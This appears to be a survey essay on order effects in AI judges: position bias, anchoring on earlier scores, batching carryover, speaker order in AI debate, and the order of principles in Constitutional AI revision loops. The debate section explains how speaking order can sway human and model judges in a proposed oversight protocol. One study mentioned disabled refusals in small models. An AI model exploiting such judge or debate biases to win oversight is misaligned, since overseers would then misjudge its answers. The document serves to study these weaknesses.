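A judge with no preference still has to pick one option when the prompt allows only "A" or "B". Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, argue that models have learned to choose a fixed position to express indifference. They asked models to choose between outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or saving a child from a terminal illness, and presented each pair in both orders. When the models had no clear favourite, GPT-4o often answered "A" in both orders, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B".

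In one example, GPT-4o chose between a car and a sum of money. It chose the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000, regardless of the order of the options. At $3,000, it answered "A" whichever option came first. GPT-4o seems to have sensible preferences here and to be close to indifferent at $3,000.

Mazeika and colleagues tested the idea more broadly by fitting a utility model to the choices, with and without averaging over the two orders. The utility model gives each outcome an average value and a spread. It predicts that the outcome with the higher average will usually be chosen, and more reliably when the gap between the averages is large compared with the spreads. When a language model answers "A" in both orders, averaging turns its answers into a 50–50 preference. For a wide range of language models, averaging improved predictions of choices that the researchers had held back. They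 consider this strong evidence that picking by position represents indifference.

The result shows that averaging removes something unrelated to the value of the outcomes, but a simple position bias would produce the same improvement. With a pull of b = 2, a judge tends to choose the first option in both orders whenever its preference d lies between −2 and 2. This judge has weak preferences, but position overrides them, and averaging would make its choices easier to predict too. Its bias would also appear only when the options are close in value, and always in the same direction, as it did for GPT-4o.

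Testing more amounts of money could separate the two explanations, which the three published amounts are too far apart to do. Suppose GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders at $3,000 and again at $4,000. It presumably prefers $4,000 to $3,000, so it can't value both sums exactly as much as the car. Either the order of the options is overriding a small preference, or the model can't rank a range of sums against the car at all.

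Another test is to let the judge call a tie. If models choose by position only because they have no other way to express indifference, they should mostly stop when they have this option. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 could call a tie but still chose the second summary in both orders for 794 pairs. This counts against indifference as a general explanation of position bias. It doesn't refute the original claim, which was about older models and preferences between outcomes, not the quality of summaries.

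Order can also matter when a judge with no preference can't simply pick the first or second item. In *The Order Effect*, Guan, Roosta and colleagues (2025) asked models whether two sentences meant the same thing, then swapped the sentences. The possible answers were "equivalent" and "not equivalent" in both orders. GPT-4o's F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, fell from 0.74 to 0.72 after the swap, while GPT-4o mini's stayed at 0.67. Without repeats in the same order to show how much the score varies by chance, a drop this small is only weak evidence of an order effect.

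How developers should label the data depends on why a judge picks "A" in both orders. A 50–50 label is correct if the judge is indifferent, but it loses information if the judge has a weak preference that position has overridden.

### What averaging repairs and what it hides

Averaging over both orders keeps either answer from benefiting from its position. It also changes the apparent size of the judge's preference, as Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *DIAL*, a study of more than 410,000 judgments from 21 AI judges. The table applies the earlier equation to a judge with a bias of b = 2.

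| Preference d | X chosen when first | X chosen when second | Average | Log-odds of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 27% | 61% | 0.45 |
| 2 | 98% | 50% | 74% | 1.05 |
| 3 | 99% | 73% | 86% | 1.83 |

The better answer wins in every row, but the preference looks weaker than it is, and the gaps between answers are no longer consistent with each other. Suppose X is 1 point better than Y and Y is 2 points better than Z, so X is 3 points better than Z. After averaging, the gap between X and Z is 1.83 if we compare them directly, but 0.45 + 1.05 = 1.50 if we add the gap between X and Y to the gap between Y and Z. A reward model gives each answer a single number, so it can't reproduce all three comparisons exactly.

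Cai and colleagues instead estimate b for each judge and remove it from the log-odds. This doesn't require showing every pair in both orders. Suppose X comes first against Y, Y comes first against Z, and Z comes first against X. Adding the three log-odds cancels out the preferences and leaves 3b. They tested this by predicting human preferences from the judges' verdicts, using only 5% of the comparisons in the reversed order. A method that ignored order did much worse than it had with balanced data, while the methods that estimated the bias remained stable.

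The correction assumes that each judge has one fixed bias. If a judge favors the first answer more when the answers are long, a single value of b will overcorrect short pairs and undercorrect long ones. Averaging treats both positions equally without this assumption, but it still distorts the size of the preference.

Averaging the two verdicts can also lose information. A 50–50 result could come from two ties, from choosing the answer shown first both times, or from choosing the answer shown second both times. Storing the verdicts separately preserves the difference and needs no extra judgments. Discarding inconsistent pairs would leave a disproportionate share of easy ones, because judges contradict themselves mostly on close pairs.

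### Reversing the speakers in a debate

Swapping two finished answers doesn't change their text, but reversing the speakers in a debate can change what both say, because the second speaker replies to the first. This matters for a proposed method of supervising AI in which two models argue for different answers and a person decides which is right. Its proponents hope the true answer is easier to defend, which would let a person judge questions they couldn't answer alone.

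Vojtěch Kovařík and Ryan Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, analysed simplified debates in which the debaters take turns revealing facts to a judge. For some questions, each new fact can reverse the judge's conclusion, so the debater who speaks last has an advantage. In a debate about a theft, for example, one debater might reveal that a witness saw the suspect at the scene. The other replies that travel records put the witness abroad that day, and the first answers that the records belong to someone with the same name. Whoever is speaking when time runs out wins. The earlier result that the order of evidence makes no difference to a Bayesian still holds, but it applies only once all the evidence is in. A debate stops before then, so the order of speakers affects which facts the judge hears.

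In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found an advantage for the first speaker. Each of 369 people read one debate between language models about a detective story. One side accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The sides alternated for six speeches, so the side that opened never spoke last. People identified the culprit 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, which is worse than guessing.

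The same side always spoke first within each story, so this was not a true swap. The correct side opened in two of the four stories, and 63% of judgments in those were right. In the other two, 41% were right, and because there were only two suspects, the remaining 59% chose the first speaker's suspect. The first speaker therefore won most of the judgments in both pairs. The stories alone could explain both results only if the culprit looked guiltier in the first pair and the innocent suspect looked guiltier in the second. With four stories, that could easily happen by chance. Running each story in both orders would show whether speaking first made the difference.

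Earlier experiments mostly addressed questions other than order effects. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, Kenton and colleagues (2024) used weaker models to judge debates between stronger ones. They mainly compared debate with a setup in which a single model argues for one answer. Judges were more accurate with debate, but this comparison can't show whether they would have decided differently if the speakers had been reversed.

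Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, reversed the speaking order while keeping the models and questions the same. In each debate, two copies of a weaker model and one stronger model spoke in turn for four rounds. The group's answer was the majority of the debaters' final answers, with no outside judge. The researchers used ten combinations of models and 798 multiple-choice questions.

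| | Stronger model speaks first | Stronger model speaks last |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger model's answer prevails | 79.8% | 58.8% |
| Group's answer is correct | 68.8% | 66.4% |

The first row covers questions where the two sides gave different answers when working alone and the group ended up with one of those answers. Which side spoke first strongly affected whose answer prevailed but affected accuracy much less, partly because the stronger model was sometimes wrong.

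When the stronger model speaks last, it responds to two copies of the weaker model, which may well agree with each other, so some of the reversal's effect could come from its being outnumbered. Deference also seems to contribute. When the researchers instructed the stronger model to be less agreeable in the last position, its answer prevailed 9.6 percentage points more often, and the group's accuracy rose by 1.6 points.

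### Why the first speaker can win in practice

In theory, the advantage of speaking last depends on having a new fact that the opponent can't answer. Liu and colleagues didn't allow new evidence, such as a travel record that discredits a witness, in the final speeches, so the last speaker could only reinterpret what people had already read. The opening speeches introduced the case to people who had not read the story, so the first speaker had a chance to shape how they understood everything that followed.

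The timing of the judgment may also matter. People in this experiment gave one verdict at the end, and Hogarth and Einhorn's belief-adjustment model allows for primacy in that format. If people had rated the suspects' guilt after every speech, the model would predict recency, and the last speaker might have done better.

The debating models are a different case because the first speaker influences the other debaters as well as the final decision. In the first round, only the first speaker answers without having read the others' views. The others may adopt its answer or spend their turns responding to it. Xu, Hooi and Qiao cite an experiment by Zhang and others (2026) that removed this influence by having models write their views independently and then presenting those views in different orders. The later views had more influence. Speaking early can therefore be an advantage in a conversation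 even if the models give more weight to what they read last.

If these explanations are right, the first speaker's advantage should shrink when final speeches can include new evidence, and it should reverse on questions where a single fact can overturn the conclusion. None of these studies has tested this. A developer who trains models to win debates would need to know, since a fixed speaking order could reward one side for when it speaks. Alternating the order would balance the advantage across debates, but an individual verdict could still be wrong because of who spoke first.

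### Influence that a swap can't detect

A swap test detects verdicts that depend on the order of the two answers, but it can miss influence that builds up over many items. Suppose an AI judge works through 200 pairs in one long prompt and starts to favour length after several long answers have won. On the next pair it will choose the longer answer in either order, so its inconsistency rate could be zero even though the earlier pairs have changed its verdict. To detect this, a researcher has to keep the pair and its order the same and change what the judge saw beforehand.

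## Tests of how earlier scores and answers affect an AI judge

An earlier score or answer can influence an AI judge's verdict only if it is in the prompt or in the text the judge has already written. Researchers can control both by shuffling the items that come before a verdict, attaching an invented score from an earlier round, or writing the judge's previous answer themselves.

### Thirty proposals in one prompt

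In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, Tianxi Li and Jie Ding had Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 each accept or reject 30 research proposals in 200 batches, using the same random orders for all three models. Gemini accepted 73.0% of the proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance.

Chance is unlikely to explain this gap of 6.4 points, but some of it would appear even if earlier verdicts had no influence on later ones. Each proposal appears once per batch, so the other 29 are slightly worse on average after an accepted proposal than after a rejected one. If the judge always gave a proposal the same verdict, this alone would produce a gap of 1/29, or about 3.4 points. Leniency that lasts a whole batch has the opposite effect, as a human rater's mood does.

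Li and Ding separate these influences with a model of the chance that the judge accepts a proposal:

P(accept) = σ(θ + β₁Y₁ + β₂Y₂ + β₃Y₃ + γF + u)

σ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry model, and θ is the proposal's quality by the judge's own standards. Y₁, Y₂ and Y₃ are 1 if the judge accepted the proposal one, two or three places earlier, and 0 otherwise. F is 1 for the first proposal in a batch and 0 for the rest, and u is the judge's leniency in that batch. This is called a Markov model because only a fixed number of recent verdicts matter. A negative β means an earlier acceptance makes another acceptance less likely.

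β₁ was negative for all three judges. For Gemini, only the latest verdict mattered, with β₁ at about −0.53. A proposal with a 73% chance after a rejection would have a 61% chance after an acceptance. GPT-5.4-mini also showed an effect from three places back. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed effects at all three distances, of −1.06, −0.38 and −0.31. If it would accept a proposal half the time after three rejections, the chance would fall to 26% if the latest verdict was an acceptance and to 15% if all three were.

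Claude Haiku 4.5 also favoured whichever proposal came first. For six equally good proposals, a simplified version of the model fitted to its decisions predicts that it would accept the first 91% of the time, the second 42%, and the other four 51–54%.

Li and Ding then collected 100 new batches to check the models' predictions of how often one verdict would follow another. The 95% prediction intervals contained 34 of the 36 observed rates. The models describe these judges well on this task but don't explain their behavior. As with the crowd workers, the cause could be the previous item or a reluctance to repeat a verdict. Separating the two would require changing the previous verdict while keeping the previous proposal the same.

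### What averaging over random orders gets right

Developers often deal with order effects by shuffling the items many times and averaging each item's verdicts. Li and Ding prove that this finds the best item, given enough batches, in a version of their model where only the latest verdict matters. The proof works because a better item always has a higher chance of acceptance in the same context, and shuffling gives all items nearly the same mix of contexts. The mixes differ slightly because no item can follow itself, so the proof requires the best item to be ahead by more than a small margin.

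Averaging can mislead when comparing two groups, such as answers from two versions of a model. Suppose version A writes one answer with θ = 1 and one with θ = −3, while both of version B's answers have θ = −1. Both versions have an average quality of −1. Without order effects, the judge would accept A's two answers 73% and 5% of the time, an average of 39%. It would accept each of B's answers 27% of the time, so A would look better only because its answers vary more in quality.

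More batches make this false difference look more certain. Li and Ding simulated two groups of 15 items with equal average quality but different spreads. Averaging put the more varied group ahead in 83% of simulations with 30 batches and 98% with 150. When they instead fitted the model and compared each group's average θ, the more varied group came out ahead about half the time, as it should.

The figures of 39% and 27% are right if a developer wants to know what share of answers the judge would accept. They are misleading only if the developer wants to compare average quality on the scale of θ, which is also the scale of Bradley–Terry rewards. This problem is not an order effect, since it would remain if every β were zero.

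In a real application, the three judges rated 30 pairs of statistical terms to compare two methods of finding related terms. The expected winner was the method favoured in an earlier human evaluation. For Gemini, averaging the verdicts gave a statistically significant result in favour of the other method, while the fitted model showed no clear winner. For Claude Haiku 4.5, averaging was inconclusive and the fitted model favoured the expected winner. For GPT-5.4-mini, both approaches favoured the expected winner. The human evaluation isn't an independent benchmark, because it comes from the paper that introduced the expected winner, and Li was that paper's lead author.

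### Balancing what comes before each item

A Williams square is a set of orders in which every item appears once in each position and comes immediately after every other item once. Four items need four orders:

| Batch | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | C | D | B | A |
| 4 | D | A | C | B |

For example, B follows A in the first batch, D in the third and C in the fourth. Random shuffling only approximates this balance, and only over many batches.

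The Williams square helps only slightly. Li and Ding simulated choosing the best of six items with a judge like Claude Haiku 4.5. The square raised the success rate of simple averaging from 46.7% to 47.9% with six batches, and from 48.1% to 51.2% with 18. It made no detectable difference with a judge like Gemini, whose acceptance rate hardly depends on position. Fitting the model to randomly shuffled batches worked about as well as the square. The square balances only which item comes immediately before another, so it doesn't balance influence from two or three places back. It also can't fix the comparison of groups, since order doesn't cause that problem.

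### A random score from an earlier round

In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues attached an earlier score to a text without changing the text. They used 20 texts of moderate to good quality, including summaries, code reviews and stories. Eight models scored each text from 0 to 5 in three conditions:

1. The judge saw no history.
2. The judge saw a note that the text was a revision.
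3. The judge saw that note, an attempt number and an earlier score.

The researchers drew the earlier score at random between 0 and just below the pass mark of 4, and presented it as genuine. The table compares the third condition with the first.

| Judge | Change in average score | Change in share passing (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
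| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

The fall in scores was statistically significant for every model except Llama 3.1 8B. The two increases in the pass rate were within the margin of error. The test used only 20 texts, so the sizes of these changes could be quite different on other material.

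These falls look like anchoring, but every earlier score was a failing grade, so a judge might also assume that a text that follows a failed attempt is weak. Varying the earlier score helps to separate the two explanations. When GPT-4.1 scored one summary, each extra point on the earlier score raised the new score by about 0.27, which is consistent with anchoring. For one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1 gave 5.0 with no history and about 4.4 with an earlier score, whether that score was 1.0 or 3.9, so having a history seems to have mattered more than the number. Kapetanovic and colleagues didn't test earlier scores above the pass mark, so their results don't show whether a high earlier score raises the new one.

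They also ran a test on 441 real cases from a system that checks messaging campaigns for prohibited content, treating human labels as the correct answers. An older classifier had mislabeled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these errors when it didn't see the old label and 11.3% when it did. The researchers attached a wrong label to each of the other 219 cases, and GPT-4.1's accuracy on them fell from 76.3% to 68.5%.

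Some reliance on a genuine old label would have been reasonable, because the older classifier was right in 49.7% of all 441 cases and GPT-4.1 without labels was right in about 48.8%. But a GPT-4.1 verdict that relied on the label was no longer an independent check.

Two remedies, asking the judge for step-by-step analysis and warning it to disregard the history, gave mixed results. On the summary, the history lowered GPT-4.1's score by 0.43 with neither remedy, 0.63 with step-by-step analysis and 0.46 with the warning. With the warning, the size of the earlier score no longer mattered, but including an earlier score still lowered the result. In the industry test, the warning worked better on the 219 cases with invented labels, where accuracy was 74.4% whether or not the judge saw the labels. On the other 222 cases, seeing the old label still reduced the correction rate from 29.7% to 22.5%.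 Developers can avoid the problem by leaving earlier scores out of the prompt.

The eight judges were all released in 2025 or earlier. Newer judges aren't clearly less biased in general. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports that across twelve bias tests, the median judge from 2026 changed 9.7 of every 100 verdicts beyond what chance would explain, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o and 14.0 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. But these general bias tests don't show how newer judges respond to an earlier score.

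### Why some judgments attract and others repel

Li and Ding found contrast, while Kapetanovic and colleagues found what looks like anchoring, probably because the earlier judgments were about different things. A judge can adopt an earlier score for the same text, since that score is an opinion about the text it is judging. An earlier proposal is a different item, so the judge can compare the current one with it.

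In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked models to decide customer requests, such as refund claims, under written policies. Each prompt included three past cases that were near-copies of the request with a few details changed. The researchers separately varied whether the facts of the past cases supported approval and which decision was recorded for them. The table gives the approval rate of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 65 requests that were close calls for the model. Without past cases, it approved 55.1%.

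| Recorded decision on the past cases | Facts supported approval | Facts supported denial |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| None shown | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| Deny | 5.6% | 28.7% |

Changing the recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised approval by about 42 points on average, pulling the judgment towards the earlier decision. When no decisions were shown, stronger past cases instead lowered approval by 26 points compared with weaker ones, perhaps because the current request looked worse beside them. GPT-5.6 Luna, a newer model than any in the prior-score experiment, showed the same pattern, with effects of 33 and 21 points.

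The results also depended on how closely the past cases resembled the request. When the cases were near-copies of a different request, changing the decisions moved DeepSeek's approval rate by only 9 points, while changing the facts still moved it by 22. This fits the other two experiments, since an earlier score for the same text should pull a judge strongly toward it, while verdicts on other proposals should have little pull, leaving contrast as the main effect.

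The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because the past cases came from a database, while Li and Ding's judges were reacting to their own verdicts. Yao and colleagues also had DeepSeek decide three clear cases itself before each request. It approved 9 points less often after three approvals than after three denials. This difference is in the direction of contrast but could be due to chance.

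Contrast might be sensible if strong past cases reveal a real weakness in the request. To check this, three people judged 40 of the requests using only the written policies. The contrast effect was about 25 points on requests they would approve and 23 on those they would deny. So when people would approve a request, strong past cases pushed DeepSeek away from the human answer. DeepSeek may still have been reasoning from details that the past cases had and the request lacked, even when the policy didn't require them.

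*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested longer histories by giving 12 models between 5 and 50 earlier questions with mostly "yes" or mostly "no" answers. A model's most common verdict on the next item changed in 15.3% of comparisons, and on average five earlier answers had about as much effect as fifty. The direction of the effect is unclear, because Temkit describes a shift towards "no" after mostly "no" answers, but by the paper's formula, the reported figures mean that "no" became less common.

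### Fixing a model's first answer

A model's answer to one question can also affect its answer to another. *Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) studied this in 22 open-weight models with 0.5 billion to 73 billion parameters. Armstrong asked each model a question such as "Is chess a sport?", wrote in "Yes" or "No" as the model's answer, and then had the model answer a second question, such as "Is chess physically demanding?" The experiment covered 3,600 ordered pairs of questions about 120 subjects.

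Armstrong calls the effect of the first answer on the second the coupling:

coupling = (log-odds of a second "Yes" after "Yes") − (log-odds of a second "Yes" after "No")

If the model would say "Yes" to the second question 73% of the time after a "Yes" to the first and 50% after a "No", the coupling is about 1. The two conversations differ in a single token, so that token must cause the difference in probability.

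In most models, changing the first answer moved the probability of a second "Yes" by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points. In 15 of the 19 instruction-tuned models, a first "Yes" made a second "Yes" less likely for more than half of the question pairs. This isn't necessarily a contrast effect, because the two answers may be logically related. For example, a model that answers "Yes" when asked whether chess is a sport is being consistent if it then answers "No" when asked whether chess is mainly a hobby.

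To find out how the first answer has this effect, Armstrong examined the models' internal activations, the lists of numbers (vectors) that a model calculates for each token. For each question, Armstrong subtracted the activations after "No" from those after "Yes" to get a direction that represents the answer. Pairs of questions with more similar directions tended to have more positive coupling, with rank correlations from 0.43 to 0.85 across models.

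Armstrong found strong evidence that one direction in the models' activations, shared across topics, carries much of the first answer's influence. Replacing each activation's component along that direction with its average value, across a range of layers, left no more than 15% of the coupling in any instruction-tuned model. Doing the same to a random direction left at least 75%.

Removing the direction had side effects. In Gemma 2 27B, perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, rose to 15 times its normal level. Leaving the first token of the text unchanged limited the increase to 10% in that model and to at most 1.3% in the other 18 instruction-tuned models. But three small models still changed more than a fifth of their answers to questions asked in isolation, including Qwen3 1.7B, which changed 40%. The direction therefore also affects a model's general tendency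 to say yes or no, so removing it isn't yet a safe way to correct a judge.

The prompt can also reverse the effect. When Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 answered as a survey respondent, 12% of pairs had a positive coupling, but when it answered as a helpful assistant, 81% did. A developer who measures carryover with one prompt therefore can't assume it will have the same direction with another.

Armstrong chose the first answers, so some were ones the model would never have given. A model might react differently to an answer it had reached itself, or to a score given with reasons. Experiments on revision loops test a related effect, a model's tendency to favor its own draft.

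### Grading items together or separately

Developers can prevent carryover between items by giving each one its own prompt, but this costs more. Xie and Alanwar measured the effect by having five models with 4 to 9 billion parameters grade the same items one at a time and in random batches of 25. The models identified harmful comments, graded students' short answers and rated reviews.

Moving items to new random batches changed 11–22% of decisions across the harm and grading tasks. Of the trivial changes tested, such as rewording the instruction, the one with the largest effect changed 4–8%. In one case, a student correctly wrote that an organism's optimum condition is within its range of tolerance. Qwen3 4B marked the answer correct when grading it alone and in one batch, but only partly correct in two other batches. Larger models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, changed 6–15% of their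 decisions between batches. The effect was much smaller, at 3–4%, on the easier task of rating reviews.

Most of the difference between batches was an order effect. Xie and Alanwar estimate that the order of the other items accounted for 42–69% of it, the item's own position for another 9–32%, and the choice of other items for about 11–22%. When they edited the judge's output partway through, replacing its earlier verdicts changed 7–23% of decisions, and replacing the other items' texts changed 9–26%. As in the refund experiment, both the earlier verdicts and the other items' texts influence the judge.

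A developer who checks only overall accuracy could easily miss the effect of batching. In the five smaller models, batching changed the probability of scoring a positive example above a negative one by at most about three percentage points. But some items' scores rise and others fall, and a small shift is enough to move a borderline item across the threshold. Xie and Alanwar calculate that if the batch accounts for only 1% of the variation in scores, moving items to a new batch changes 4.5% of decisions when the threshold is at the median.

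Repeating the grading only partly removes the effect of batching. Grading the same batch in nine orders and taking the majority verdict left 52–60% of the verdict changes between batches. The majority verdict over 15 different batches differed from the verdict when items were graded one at a time on 8–18% of items, so batching also shifts some verdicts consistently. For example, Gemma 4 flagged 49% of comments as harmful when it graded them one at a time and 31% when it graded them in batches.

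Grading items separately keeps the verdict on one from depending on the others, and Xie and Alanwar recommend it for ambiguous items. It isn't always more accurate, since the larger models ranked harmful comments slightly better in batches. It also takes more computation, but much of that comes from processing the same instructions repeatedly, which a service can avoid by storing the processed instructions and reusing them.

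A judge that checks one answer against several criteria can likewise assess them all in a single call or each in a separate call. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, compared the two methods, then used the judgments to train small models with GRPO. The single call made judges less accurate in seven of eight settings. Models trained on judgments from separate calls scored higher in ten of 16 comparisons, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

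Zhang and colleagues found their clearest order effect within a single judgment. Models trained using judges that gave a verdict before writing a critique had or tied for the highest average score in 12 of 16 comparisons. The other judges wrote the critique first or omitted it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge can write a mistaken critique and then anchor on it. With the weaker judge, putting the verdict first raised one model's score on a science test from 0.371 to 0.414. With the stronger judge, the differences were mostly within run-to-run noise. The study is unusual in measuring how an order effect in the judgment carries over to the trained model.

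### Using a scored example as calibration

Developers sometimes show a judge a scored example to give it a reference point, which judges often need. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that on a 1,000-point essay scale, the most lenient and the harshest of twelve judges were 219 points apart. Changing a model's version could shift its scores by up to 133 points.

Examples can improve an AI judge's grading. *Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models* (2025) tested six models on bioinformatics coursework. A rubric alone made grading stricter, and a rubric with graded examples gave the best results. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) recommends including a reference answer that deserves full marks.

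Showing the judge a scored example may help little when it only has to pick the best answer. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 1,753 questions with four answers each. It picked the best answer 71.7% of the time without an example, 72.4% after seeing a good answer with its score and 73.8% after seeing a bad one. When the researchers averaged eight scores per answer, accuracy was 81.5% without an example and 81.7% with a bad answer as the example. Adding one sentence about what to look for raised accuracy more, by 3.0 points with a single score per answer and 2.1 points with eight.

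Calibration uses the same kind of influence that causes carryover, but applies it equally to every answer. Lail and Markham showed the same example before all four answers to a question, so no answer benefited from following a weaker one. The example could still help one answer if it resembled that answer more than the others. The refund experiment suggests that this risk is greatest when the example is nearly identical to one of the answers, because a mistaken score for the example would then move that answer's score in the wrong direction.

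## Experiments on critique and revision loops

In a critique-revision loop, an early critique can influence the final text by changing the draft that later rounds revise. It can also influence later revisions through the conversation history, if earlier drafts and the comments on them remain in the model's context.

### The supervised stage of Constitutional AI

Bai and colleagues built the best-known loop of this kind as the first stage of Constitutional AI. They began with a model trained only to be helpful, which often complied with harmful requests. The loop works like this:

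1. The model receives a prompt designed to provoke a harmful answer and writes a draft. In one example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi, and the draft recommends an app for it.
2. A program draws one of 16 principles at random. Each principle pairs a request for a critique with a request for a revision, such as finding anything harmful or illegal in the answer and then rewriting the answer without it.
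3. The model writes the critique.
4. The model rewrites its answer. In the example, it now advises against the idea because it would invade the neighbour's privacy.
5. The program puts the new answer in place of the old one, draws another principle and repeats the critique and revision. Each prompt gets four revisions.
6. The developers fine-tune a pretrained model on the revised answers. They add ordinary answers to harmless requests so that the model stays helpful.

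Bai and colleagues ran the loop on 182,831 prompts. They write in their overview that they fine-tuned on the final revisions, but in their methods section that they used the revisions from every round. This matters for order effects because an early principle affects the final revisions only through those of its changes that survive later rounds. If developers train on every round, the model also learns directly from answers written under the first principle alone.

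In step 5, the new answer replaces the old one, so the model starts each round without its earlier drafts and critiques. Earlier rounds can affect later ones only through the current draft.

### One note revised in two orders

The 16 principles all concerned harm, and many were quite similar, so their order may have made little difference. Order should matter more when principles conflict. Suppose a teacher asks for a note to parents and mentions that Sam Lee has chickenpox and was last in class on 4 May. A privacy principle would require removing details that could identify someone, while a helpfulness principle would require giving readers the dates they need.

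| | Privacy first | Helpfulness first |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | Sam Lee has chickenpox. Spots can take three weeks to appear. | Sam Lee has chickenpox. Spots can take three weeks to appear. |
| After one round | A pupil has chickenpox. Spots can take three weeks to appear. | Sam Lee, last in class on 4 May, has chickenpox. Watch for spots until 25 May. |
| After two rounds | A pupil, last in class on 4 May, has chickenpox. Watch for spots until 25 May. | A pupil has chickenpox. Watch for spots until 25 May. |

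The privacy-first note lets parents identify Sam by remembering who was away on 5 May. The helpfulness-first note protects Sam's privacy and still tells parents how long to watch for spots.

As with training stages, reversing the order also changed which principle came last. Two notes that both had the privacy round last show the effect of earlier rounds. After the privacy round alone, the note says only that spots can take three weeks to appear. When a helpfulness round came first, the note says to watch until 25 May. The date remains because the privacy principle gives no reason to delete it.

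### Revisions, principles and critiques

Bai and colleagues scored the drafts and revisions with reward models trained on human choices. Harmlessness scores rose with each of the four revisions, while helpfulness scores fell. When the researchers read samples, they found that the first revision almost always removed most of the harm and that the benefit of later ones was less obvious. They caution that reward-model scores become less reliable at the high end, where the later revisions scored.

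Using more principles did not noticeably change the harmlessness scores. The researchers expected a larger set to produce more varied answers, which would help the later reinforcement learning, but they did not measure variety.

Bai and colleagues also tried skipping the critique and asking for a revision directly. Smaller models wrote less harmful revisions when they critiqued the draft first. For larger models, critiquing first made little difference, and even the 52-billion-parameter model often wrote inaccurate or exaggerated critiques. They kept the critiques partly because they make the model's reasoning easier to inspect. If a large model revises almost as well without a critique, an order effect in its revisions probably comes more from the principles and drafts than from the wording of the critiques.

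### What random principles hide

Drawing principles at random prevents any one order from dominating the training data. If privacy-first and helpfulness-first notes differ, the data will contain both kinds in roughly equal numbers. This balances the order effect across prompts but doesn't remove it from individual answers. It also doesn't measure the effect, because each prompt gets only one sequence.

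Records of such a loop could still be used to measure order effects. With 16 principles, the first two rounds use principle A and then principle B for about one prompt in 256, or about 714 of the 182,831 prompts. A researcher who had stored the draws could compare the second revisions of these prompts with those of the 714 or so that got B then A. Samples of that size should be enough to detect an average difference of about 0.15 standard deviations. The researcher could also compare prompts that had the same last principle but different first ones. Bai and colleagues do not report either comparison.

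Literature searches found no study that applies the same principles or critiques to a draft in different orders. Such a study would need to repeat each order, because results vary between runs. Its designers would also have to choose when the model writes the critiques. If it writes a new one each round, the second critique depends on the first revision. If it writes them all from the original draft, their text stays the same in both orders, but a later critique may apply to a sentence that is no longer in the draft.

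The closest evidence comes from *Order Matters* (2025), which gave models the same constraints on an answer in different orders. When the constraints arrived over several rounds, two Llama 3 models performed about 25% better with the hardest constraints first than with the easiest first. Order mattered less when all the constraints came in one prompt. The constraints were instructions for writing an answer rather than criticisms of an existing one, and the models are now old, but the result suggests that order could matter in revision loops too. *Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026) varies the order of a constitution's clauses, but within a single prompt.

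Some newer methods apply all the relevant principles at once. In *Reflect* (2026), the model writes one critique and one revision that cover every principle the draft scored poorly on. With only one round, the order of rounds can't affect the result, although the principles still appear in some order within the prompt.

### Replications with other models

*Statutory AI* (Delage, Canu and colleagues, 2026) compared the original four-round loop with a single round on 1,000 adversarial prompts. In the single round, the model saw all the articles of French criminal law that the researchers had selected for that type of request. The table shows the share of answers that GPT-5 judged harmful.

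| Model | Before revision | Four rounds, random principles | One round, relevant laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.3% | 14.5% | 3.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.6% | 29.5% | 21.8% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 57.3% | 14.9% | 5.0% |

The original loop still removed most of the harm, but the single round removed more in less than half the time. This doesn't show that applying principles one after another is harmful, because the laws were chosen to fit each request, while the random principles might have little to do with the request. The single-round instructions were also stricter, for example ruling out harmful content even in fiction. A fairer test of order would give the same laws one at a time.

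Small models often fail at the critique step. Chacón Menke and Tan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, ran one round of critique and revision on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, after disabling their tendency to refuse. The two models based on Llama became much less harmful. Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 improved little, mostly because they did not notice the harm, and some critiques suggested ways to improve a harmful answer. Llama 3.1 often noticed the harm in its first draft but kept the harmful content and added warnings to it.

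In *Constitution or Collapse?*, Zhang (2025) had Llama 3 8B revise its own answers under random principles, then trained a model on the results using SFT followed by DPO. The share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 71% to 42%, and the average score on a conversation benchmark fell by 9.8%. The trained model also began repeating its closing pleasantries over and over. Zhang traced this to the SFT data, where many final revisions ended in strings of repeated emojis.

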